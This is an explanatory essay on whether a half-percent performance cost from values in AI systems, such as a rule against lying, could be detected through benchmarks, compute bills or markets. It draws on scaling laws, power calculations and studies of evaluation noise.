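# Can small performance costs in AI systems be detected by tests, users and markets?

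## What is the small cost, and who could select against it?

Some people argue that competition among advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will remove any goal or value that makes a system even slightly less efficient. An AI system with a rule against lying, or with some aim beyond its assigned work, uses extra processor time and memory and occasionally misses a profitable opportunity. A rival without the trait avoids these losses. If the rival then wins more customers or funding, or makes more copies of itself, systems like it end up with most of the resources, and the trait disappears even though nobody wanted that to happen.

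The *overhead* of such a trait is the extra resources a system uses, or the performance it loses, because it has the trait. The *lean variant* is the same system without the trait. A *selector* is anyone or anything that determines which systems survive, multiply or attract money. The running example is a *half-percent overhead*, where the trait makes a system use 0.5% more compute (processor time) for the same work. A job that takes the lean variant 1,000 processor-hours takes the system with the trait 1,005. The 0.5% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the overhead of any actual value.

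### The case that leaner agents win

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gave an early and fairly complete version of the argument. He imagines a world where human minds run as software ("uploads") and can copy themselves. Some uploads start buying in skills they used to exercise themselves. They get arithmetic from one supplier, language from another, and eventually even decisions about their own lives. Others prefer to keep doing these things themselves and are outcompeted because they are less efficient. In a second scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, sport and philosophy disappear because they no longer help anyone to survive and multiply.

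Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and pursue things for their own sake, and he describes two ways they can lose. Rivals may take over their resources until they die out. Or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth shrinks indefinitely. The second way matters more for small costs because it requires only a difference in growth rates, without anyone attacking or rejecting anyone else. Powers that foresee defeat may also cut back on eudaemonic activities before any rival overtakes them, but this requires someone to know, or at least believe, that the cost exists.

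Bostrom aims to undermine confidence that evolution tends towards good results, rather than to predict this outcome, and he considers ways to avoid it. Play and art might persist as costly signals of fitness, as the peacock's tail does, though he suspects that an audit would do the same job more efficiently. The paper gives no size for the cost and assumes that the fitness-maximisers prevail. The "eighth decimal" remark suggests that no saving is too small to count, though he probably didn't mean it literally. In a measure close to 1, the eighth decimal is one part in a hundred million, and a half-percent overhead is half a million times larger.

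Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, divided the cost into two kinds in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* The first is the cost of pointing an AI at a goal. Goodness is harder to measure than clicks, so a developer who wants a system to pursue goodness may have to do extra work, a disadvantage AI researchers call an *alignment tax*. The second comes from the content of the goal. A system with an absolute rule against deception may lose a negotiation to one without the rule, however easy the rule was to put in. Carlsmith argues that technical progress could eliminate the first cost without reducing the second. The two probably also arise at different times, the first mostly for the developer before release and the second whenever the system acts.

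The cost of content, meaning what an agent values, depends largely on what Carlsmith, borrowing from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use what they gain. A utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips would gather resources, fight and bargain in the same way, and act differently only at the end. If the assumption held exactly, the values would cost almost nothing during the competition, little more than the memory needed to store an intention. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false in important ways, because good agents may refuse to cheat, have frail humans to protect, stop to reflect, or spend resources on preventing gradual change in their own values.

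His extreme case is a "locust-like" value system that wants only to grow and consume. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, a trade even the paperclip machine would turn down. The 1% is illustrative and has no evidence behind it. In the discussion afterwards, he concedes that the argument lets him pick the rival from all possible value systems. This is a weakness when costs are small, because the systems that actually compete may never include the one rival with the advantage.

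*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, applies similar reasoning to goals that nobody would mind losing. It disputes a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The essay accepts that such minds are possible but argues that a petty goal would not survive training, self-modification and competition. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would have to keep the concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changed, repeatedly translating a human-scale notion of bent wire into new terms. Keeping such a goal "carries an alignment tax", and a system that does so "may lose" to rivals that seek power more directly. This tax comes from keeping a goal, whereas Carlsmith's cost of pointing comes from giving a system the goal in the first place.

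*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the translation is not a problem at human scale and begins to matter only in a contest for the far future. The overhead depends on how often the translation has to happen, which the paper does not specify. If a system redoes the translation only when its concepts change, the overhead is spread over everything it does until the next change. One day of computing each year, for example, is an overhead of about 0.27%. If the system has to consult the translation at every decision, the total could be far higher, or far lower if each consultation is trivial.

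In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge questioned whether hard competition strips values away. He pointed to plankton, which compete fiercely in nearly uniform water without a single super-plankton taking over. He explains this partly by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes common because other types gain by specialising against it. He also argues that kindness, and anger at cheats, arose *through* competition because they make cooperation work. On this view, some values improve performance, and variants without them lose. Millidge says this depends on roughly equal power, repeated dealings and reputations, and he is unsure that AI systems will meet these conditions. Even if they do, the argument from cooperation gives no reason to expect a value to survive if it lowers performance by half a percent and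 brings no benefit in return.

So writers have paid much more attention to the direction of the pressure than to its strength. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), an essay on which values would come to dominate civilisations that spread through space, is unusually open about this. It says the premise that expansion-minded values expand more is uncontroversial, expects disagreement to start with the question "How strong is the selection effect?", and calls its own treatment of that question shallow. Bostrom, Carlsmith and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* leave open both how strong the pressure is and whether someone choosing between two systems could tell which one carried the performance cost.

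### Who selects, and what they observe

Developers are best placed to select against a small performance cost. A company that trains AI models constantly chooses which training run to continue, which candidate to release and which old model to retire. It has scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), records of its training runs, data on how users behave in live experiments, and its own computing bills. But it can compare a version with the performance cost to one without it only if it has built both. A developer that gives every model the same values from the start has no model without those values for comparison.

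Customers see the price, the speed, and whether the answers were good for their work, but not the compute used. A half-percent overhead affects them only if the developer passes it on as a slightly higher price or slightly worse service, and the developer may absorb it instead.

Investors observe the overhead of one trait in one model only indirectly, through the whole company's revenue, costs, growth and product releases. Salaries, chip prices, marketing and the competence of management also affect these. An investor could still penalise the trait without having heard of it, if it made a visible difference to the company's overall results.

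Unlike the other selectors, growth needs no observer. When the owners of AI systems reinvest what the systems earn, a version that does the same work with fewer resources leaves more for the next round of copies, and that saving compounds. This is the mechanism behind Bostrom's shrinking share.

These selectors may not all favor the same traits. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness has a single measure, noting that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A trait that raises computing bills by half a percent might please customers, or it might cost more on some kinds of task than on others.

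### How small a difference can a test find?

Developers, customers and investors share one obstacle, which is that results vary by chance. A coin is enough to show how much this matters.

Suppose a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, and someone who does not know this wants to test whether it is fair. In 100 tosses, even a fair coin typically lands about five heads above or below 50. This typical distance between a measured average and the true one is the *standard error*. For the share of heads from a fair or nearly fair coin, it equals 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tosses, or 5 percentage points at 100 tosses and 0.5 points at 10,000.

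The tester must now decide how odd a result has to be to count against the coin. The usual convention, *significance* at the 5% level, sets cut-offs that a fair coin would cross only 5% of the time. They lie 1.96 standard errors on either side of one half, so with 10,000 tosses they are at 49.02% and 50.98%. The crooked coin averages 50.5%, well inside them, and will cross a cut-off in only about 17% of such experiments. This probability of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect is real is the *power* of the test.

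Researchers commonly ask for a power of 80%. To get it, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the cut-off and another 0.84 so that four results in five land beyond it. The smallest effect that meets this standard is the *minimum detectable effect*. With 10,000 tosses it is 1.4 points, which means a coin that lands heads 51.4% of the time. As a formula,

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ / √n

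where n is the number of observations and σ (sigma) is the spread of a single observation, 0.5 for a coin. Turned round to give the sample size, it reads

n = (2.8 × σ / effect)²

The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, because the effect is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as much.

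| True share of heads | Distance from a fair coin | Tosses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | about 780 |
| 50.5% | 0.5 points | about 78,500 |
| 50.05% | 0.05 points | about 7.85 million |

A bias in the eighth decimal would take about 20 million billion tosses. At a thousand tosses a second, that is some 620,000 years.

A selector choosing between two AI systems has a harder task than this tester, who knows how a fair coin behaves. With two coins of unknown bias, each adds its own chance error, and detecting a half-point difference between them takes about 157,000 tosses of each. The number of observations needed also grows with the square of σ, the noise in each one, so a test design that halves the noise needs only a quarter as many. A good design can therefore help more than a large budget. These calculations assume independent tosses. If the tosses share a source of error, such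 as a gust of wind that tips a thousand coins at once, the extra coins add much less information than their number suggests.

Compute use and test scores are measured in different units, so a system that uses 0.5% more compute could lose much less than half a point on a test. Detecting that smaller loss would take a correspondingly larger sample.

### The claim under test

Under the inverse-square rule, enough independent data will reveal any real difference. A small cost is therefore "unmeasurable" only in the sense that detecting it takes a larger sample than a selector can collect, or would pay for, before having to choose.

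A trait is *nearly neutral* when it has a real cost, but one so small that whether the trait spreads depends more on chance than on the cost. The idea comes from population genetics, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. The larger the population, the smaller the cost has to be for this to happen.

Carlsmith doesn't count contests of pure luck as competition. His example is the card game War, which no one can be good at, so its players can't be ranked. A market could be a real competition between systems that differ by 20% in performance, but be very similar to War when they differ by only half a percent.

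In its strong form, the claim is that an unmeasurable cost is nearly neutral however many competitors there are. If so, Bostrom's argument does not apply to small costs, and a developer could build in values at an overhead of half a percent without competition reliably removing them. The claim depends on two inferences. The first is that if no selector can measure the cost, nothing selects against it. Growth puts this in doubt because it works without measurement. The second is that what holds for a contest between two rivals, where luck may well decide, also holds for a contest among a million. But averaging over many independent copies might reduce the effect of luck across the whole population, as extra tosses do for the tester.

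## What would a half-percent overhead change in a score, a bill or a release date?

A developer whose system carries a half-percent overhead can keep the computing budget fixed and accept a slightly worse model, or keep the quality fixed and spend more money or time. A lower score, a higher bill and a later release are therefore mostly alternative effects of the same overhead, and adding them up would count it more than once.

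If the overhead applies during training and the budget is fixed, the system gets 1/1.005 as much useful training as the lean variant, or about 0.5% less. That reduction can be converted into a change in loss or score. If the trait uses compute only when the finished system runs, the training loss doesn't change, and the score changes only if the developer limits the compute spent on each answer.

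### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in *nats*, and lower is better.

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as models and their training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the most widely used one in 2022, after training more than 400 models in the work that led to a model called Chinchilla:

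L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*.

Training compute C is roughly proportional to model size N times the amount of training text D, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. With the best balance, N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), so the model-size term A / N^α shrinks as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data term shrinks at the same rate, so the reducible loss falls as a power law in compute, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also derives, with the exponent αβ/(α+β).

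Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give an exponent of 0.155. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted new constants, which give 0.178. They found that the original constants fitted those runs poorly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the values they printed and their fitting program had stopped too early. Another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), implies about 0.20.

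With a compute exponent of 0.178, half a percent less compute raises the reducible loss by 0.089%. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats and a total loss of 1.97 nats. The overhead adds about 0.00014 nats. The original constants give 0.00018 and the 2026 refit gives 0.00012, so the choice of fit makes little difference here. A loss of 1.97 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 13.9% for the correct next token, and the overhead lowers that by about 0.002 percentage points.

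An older formula gives a somewhat larger figure. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) treated the whole loss as a power of compute, with no floor E. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the exponent as only about 0.050, but it applies to the entire loss. The overhead would add 0.0005 nats to a loss of 2 nats.

All these figures assume well-tuned training and a good balance between model size and data. They also extrapolate from smaller runs, since the 2026 refit used only runs of less than 10^21 arithmetic operations and training Chinchilla took several hundred times that limit. The formulas describe an average trend, but two runs of the same training recipe differ slightly by chance.

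### Benchmark score

A benchmark score is closer than training loss to what customers care about. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They stay low while the questions are too hard, then rise, and flatten when few questions remain unsolved. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to the top scores of thousands of models on six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also described newer ones well. But on difficult mathematics, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

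For the slope of the curve, the most useful source is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using two equations:

score = S(a × (capability − difficulty))

capability = k × ln(compute) + constant

S is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve whose slope is 1/4 where the score is 50%. The constant a describes how steep the curve is for a particular benchmark. The researchers set it to 1 for their reference benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, comparing only models trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168.

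Near a score of 50%, doubling the compute adds 0.168 × 0.693 × 1/4, or about 2.9 percentage points. The half-percent overhead lowers the score by 0.168 × 0.005 × 1/4, or about 0.02 points. Across the three LLaMA generations, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the loss would be between 0.015 and 0.025 points.

The effect is even smaller where scores level off as compute increases. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and estimates that ten times as much compute adds only one or two points at the top end. This estimate is rough because it depends on the shape of a single fitted curve.

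| Benchmark and score | Points lost to a half-percent overhead | One more wrong answer in about |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as steep as the reference, near 50% | 0.04 | 2,400 questions |
| Reference benchmark, near 50% | 0.02 | 4,800 questions |
| Reference benchmark, near 90% | 0.008 | 13,000 questions |
| MMLU-Pro, flat top of the curve | 0.002 to 0.004 | 23,000 to 46,000 questions |

Other differences between models can easily hide an effect of this size. Zhang and colleagues found that, among models that had not yet received the final training that prepares them for use, one trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less.

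### Time

Developers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls from year to year, a trend called *algorithmic progress*. A half-percent overhead is therefore equivalent to a delay, which is the time better methods take to make up the difference.

If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in days is

365 × ln(1.005) / ln(g)

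Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a factor of about 6 a year, which makes the wait almost exactly one day. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. For models with the best algorithms of their time, their central estimate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait to make up a half-percent overhead |
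|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 days |
| 6 times | 1.0 day |
| 9 times | 20 hours |
| 50 times | 11 hours |

The calculation treats progress as smooth, although improvements arrive in jumps. It also assumes that the trait doesn't slow research. The delay then stays at about a day, because the lean variant remains 0.5% cheaper to train. The delay could grow if the overhead also made the developer's research assistants less productive.

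A developer in a hurry could instead run the same chips for longer. A training run of 100 days would need another 12 hours.

Either delay is tiny compared with the gap between rival models. The ten most capable models in the late-2025 data of Ho and colleagues lay within about 0.2 units of each other on the capability scale, while the overhead lowers capability by about 0.0008 units. That spread was some 240 times larger than the overhead's effect and amounted to more than four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 units a year. A buyer choosing among those ten models would have been comparing differences of months, while the overhead would have made a difference of a day at most.

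### Money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Half a percent of that is about $45 million.

This assumes that the overhead applies to the whole bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.38 billion and estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. A trait that requires half a percent more compute only when customers use the system would have added $12 million, and one that requires it only in training, research and internal use would have added about $30 million.

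More recent figures are larger. Anthropic's short-term compute alone cost about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and half a percent of that is $25 million. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Half a percent of those payments would be about $350 million. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, and half a percent of that would be $4.3 billion.

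Removing the trait might not reduce these payments, because a company under contract for chips pays for them anyway, but it would free capacity. Anthropic describes its compute as one pool shared by all its work and says that customer demand exceeds what it can supply, so the freed capacity could serve more customers. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that average rate, $45 million of freed compute would have brought in about $80 million. The true figure could be higher or lower, because additional customers might bring in more or less revenue per dollar of compute than the average.

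Sums like these would pay for many engineers to look for waste, but they are only half a percent of the bill. Anthropic's bill nearly quadrupled in a year, growing by half a percent about every 1.4 days, so nobody could find the overhead by watching the total. To find it, someone would have to know what the same work would have cost without the trait, perhaps by using tools built to find small computing costs.

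An overhead can therefore be almost undetectable in scores and still cost a lot of money. The trait that costs Anthropic $45 million in half a year might change one answer in several thousand on a benchmark. A developer that compares only scores is unlikely to notice it, but one that examines its computing costs closely has good reason to look for it.

### Half a percent of compute and half a point of success

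A trait can also make a system fail more often without using any extra compute. Suppose the lean variant succeeds at 80% of its tasks and the variant with the trait at 79.5%. This is a *direct loss* of half a percentage point, or one more failure in every 200 tasks. Carlsmith's negotiator, which loses some deals because it will not deceive, is an example.

A half-percent compute overhead lowers a score near the middle of the reference benchmark by about 0.02 points. A direct loss of half a point is 24 times larger, though either could naturally be called "half a percent." On a benchmark twice as steep, the direct loss is still 12 times larger.

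The difference is just as large in compute. An overhead of about 13% would lower a system's score on the reference benchmark by half a point through compute alone, and about 6% would do the same on the steeper benchmark. At the top of MMLU-Pro, where extra compute raises scores very little, it would take an overhead of at least 78%. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, about 24 days of progress would offset a 13% overhead.

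These equivalents compare only sizes, and extra compute might not repair a direct loss. For example, a larger model might negotiate better in general, but a rule against lying would still prevent deals that depend on a lie.

A compute overhead raises the computing bill but barely changes the score, while a direct loss lowers the score and may leave the bill unchanged. Failed tasks can still cost money through repeated attempts or lost customers. A trait can cause both an overhead and a direct loss, as when a system spends time checking whether an action is honest and then declines to take it.

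Because of the inverse-square rule, the gap in the number of test questions needed is even larger than these ratios. If the noise in each answer is the same, detecting the compute overhead through its effect on scores takes roughly 140 to 570 times as many independent questions as detecting the direct loss.

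## How many test questions would it take to see the cost?

A developer has to tell a real loss apart from chance, whether it is a direct loss of 0.5 points or the 0.02 to 0.04 points lost to a half-percent compute overhead. The arithmetic is the same as for detecting a crooked coin, but the developer can make the loss easier to detect by running the same test on both variants, many times each.

### Standard errors of scores and differences

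Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The developer wants to know the average score over the whole pool but sees only the average over the sample. If a system answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE(A) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a system that scores 70% on 500 questions, this is 2.05 points. If a second system with the same score takes a different set of 500 questions, the two errors combine:

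SE(A − B), unpaired = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

That gives 2.9 points. When both systems answer the same questions, the developer can use a *paired comparison*, which takes the difference on each question and averages those. An unusually hard set of questions pulls both scores down together, and the subtraction removes this part of the error:

SE(A − B), paired = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

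Here r is the correlation between the two systems' question-by-question results. It is 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 if their results are unrelated. With r = 0.5 the standard error falls back to 2.05 points, so a paired test needs half as many questions as an unpaired one. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra answers.

These formulas assume that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a system that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller advises using a *clustered* standard error, which adds a term to the squared error for how much results within a group vary together. For scores of Anthropic's own models, the correction multiplied the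 standard error by 3.05 on DROP, by 1.88 on MGSM and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

Miller also recommends a power calculation before running a test. His formula separates two sources of chance. *Prediction noise* arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. *Data noise* arises because a benchmark holds one sample of questions and not another. At 80% power and 5% significance,

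n = 2.8² × (V_data + V_A / K_A + V_B / K_B) / effect²

V_data is the variance across questions of the true gap between the systems. V_A and V_B are the variances of each system's repeated answers to one question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers the developer averages for each question. In one of Miller's examples, with plausible but invented values and no prediction noise, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

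### How noisy real benchmarks are

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured such values instead of assuming them. The study compared pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers, including about 1,000 per question on the mathematics test MATH500.

Wang found that each benchmark has a predictable amount of noise. When two models of similar ability each answer every question once, the variance of the difference on one question is close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. Unrelated results would have twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. Wang explains this by assuming that each question has its own chance u of being answered correctly, usually near 0 or 1. Two models then disagree on that question with probability 2u(1 − u), which is small except for questions of middling difficulty.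 Averaged over his assumed distribution of u, this is exactly p(1 − p).

He also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On MATH500 it was about twice as large, measured as a standard error. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it was about six times as large. Averaging repeated answers can therefore remove most of the error in a paired comparison. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them:

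| Test on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference that reaches 5% significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

A true difference equal to the figure in the last column would reach significance only about half the time. To do so 80% of the time, it has to be 1.43 times as large, so the minimum detectable effect on HumanEval is roughly 3 to 6 points even with the best design. The usual error bars also tend to be much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, according to the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

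Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as a shortcut for removing prediction noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the data variance of its score triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the noise from the answers but increased the noise from the questions, leaving the total about the same.

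### The half-percent loss on a benchmark

Suppose the lean variant answers 70% of questions correctly. By Wang's rule, the variance of the paired difference is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. To detect a direct loss of 0.5 points, the developer needs

n = 2.8² × 0.21 / 0.005² ≈ 66,000 questions

A compute overhead lowers the score on a steep benchmark by 0.04 points, 12.5 times less than the direct loss of 0.5 points. Detecting it takes about 10 million questions, 156 times as many as detecting the direct loss. On the reference benchmark, the overhead lowers the score by 0.02 points, which takes about 41 million questions to detect. A benchmark of 500 questions has a minimum detectable effect of 5.7 points, more than eleven times the direct loss and about 140 times the 0.04-point loss.

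Averaging improves these figures by an amount that depends on the ratio of data noise to prediction noise. The table uses both of Wang's ratios, one-half for typical pairs of finished models and one-sixth for closely related ones.

| Test design, at 70% accuracy | Questions to detect 0.5 points | Questions to detect 0.04 points | Minimum detectable effect with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 132,000 per variant | 21 million per variant | 8.1 points |
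| Paired, one answer | 66,000 | 10 million | 5.7 points |
| Paired, unlimited answers, typical pair | 13,200 | 2.1 million | 2.6 points |
| Paired, 36 answers, close relatives | 3,600 | 560,000 | 1.3 points |
| Paired, unlimited answers, close relatives | 1,800 | 280,000 | 0.9 points |

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed but takes more computing. With 36 answers to each of 3,600 questions, each variant must produce about 128,000 answers, nearly twice as many as in the paired test with one answer per question. A developer would accept that because good questions are scarce and more answers only take processor time.

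Repeating the same questions can't get past the limit in the last row. In Wang's example, one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and another always gets the same 52 right. Asking again gives the same scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the number right typically varies by about five from one set to the next. A developer who cares only about those 100 questions can ignore this variation, but most developers want to know how a system will do on work it hasn't seen.

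But data noise can be small. If a trait lowers the chance of success by the same amount on every question, enough repeated answers to any set of questions will reveal the gap. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. He adds that such a gap may not matter in use, because if each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both will score almost 100%.

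Developers don't have to require statistical significance either. If they keep whichever variant scores higher on a 500-question paired test, they would choose the lean variant about 60% of the time when the true loss is 0.5 points, and about 51% of the time when it is 0.04 points.

### Variants that are almost copies

Wang's rule describes ordinary pairs of models, but two variants that differ in one small trait might agree on far more questions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which is better. If these make up a share d of the n questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 × √(d / n).

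*PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) applied a stricter version, with significance at the 1% level, to its own benchmark of 322 customer-support messages in twelve languages. The systems tested send each message to one of three departments. The top five fine-tuned systems disagreed on only 3.6% of items on average, and the smallest difference the benchmark could detect among them was still about 3.6 points. Even copies of the same system that differed only in their random training seed answered 2.7% of items differently.

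If 2.7% is a realistic floor, a developer could detect a loss of 0.5 points with about 8,500 questions and a loss of 0.04 points with about 1.3 million. The floor is probably higher for language models that write long answers, because these classifiers make a single choice among three options.

There is evidence that the method works on language models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) used a one-sided form of McNemar's test to look for damage from techniques that make a model cheaper to run. The test detected a small loss of accuracy in one version of Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a p-value of 0.000017, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

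A loss is easiest to detect when it is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose two variants behave identically except on one task in 200, where a rule against lying makes one of them fail. A test of about 1,600 tasks would include about eight such failures, and six are enough for significance if the other variant never fails where this one succeeds. That gives the test 80% power, which required 66,000 tasks in the earlier calculation. But both variants must behave identically on every other task, and AI systems are rarely that consistent.

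### Agents that never run the same way twice

An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary by chance. They used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a fault in a real program and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

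The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation from run to run, a measure of the typical spread, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. In one run it then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

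Wang's model predicts this spread well in at least some cases. The model implies a standard deviation of 1.5 points from prediction noise alone for an agent that solves 35% of 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 points for two agents that solved 34.4% and 34.9%.

For comparing two agents, their power formula is

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

At the median spread, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, 0.5 points takes about 142 runs, or 71,000 attempts per agent, and 0.04 points takes about 22,000 runs. These numbers account only for prediction noise, since every run uses the same 500 tasks. After 142 runs, a developer would have good evidence of which agent was better on those tasks, but weaker evidence about other software problems.

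A large developer could afford 142 runs of a small model. Bjarnason and colleagues' 80 runs on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU hours, so 142 runs of each of two similar variants would take about 12,400. Frontier agents on long tasks cost much more. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict how laboratory experiments would turn out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, cost an average of $65.91 per task at list prices. At that price, 66,000 tasks would cost about $4.3 million per variant, and 10 million tasks would cost nearly $680 million. The larger total is many times the $45 million that a half-percent overhead would have cost Anthropic in half a year. With the cheapest model in the study, at $0.22 per task, the totals would be about $14,500 and $2.3 million. The developer's own costs would probably be below list prices.

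In the same study, Tu and colleagues tested current agents on 100 public tasks, using thirteen combinations of model and settings, and found significant differences in only 17 of the 78 possible pairs. Those differences were large, from 0.14 to 0.29 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, though it typically cost 5.3 times as much per task. A test of 100 tasks is therefore unlikely to reveal an effect of half a percent.

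### Differences in how the test runs

More questions reduce chance error, but they don't correct for a difference in test conditions that affects every question for one system. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allowance, and the loosest had no cap.

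The model scored 6 points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest limit. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and changes in score were within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages, and its success rate rose by almost 4 points. In a similar test on SWE-bench problems, giving the model up to five times the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the test conditions are documented and matched.

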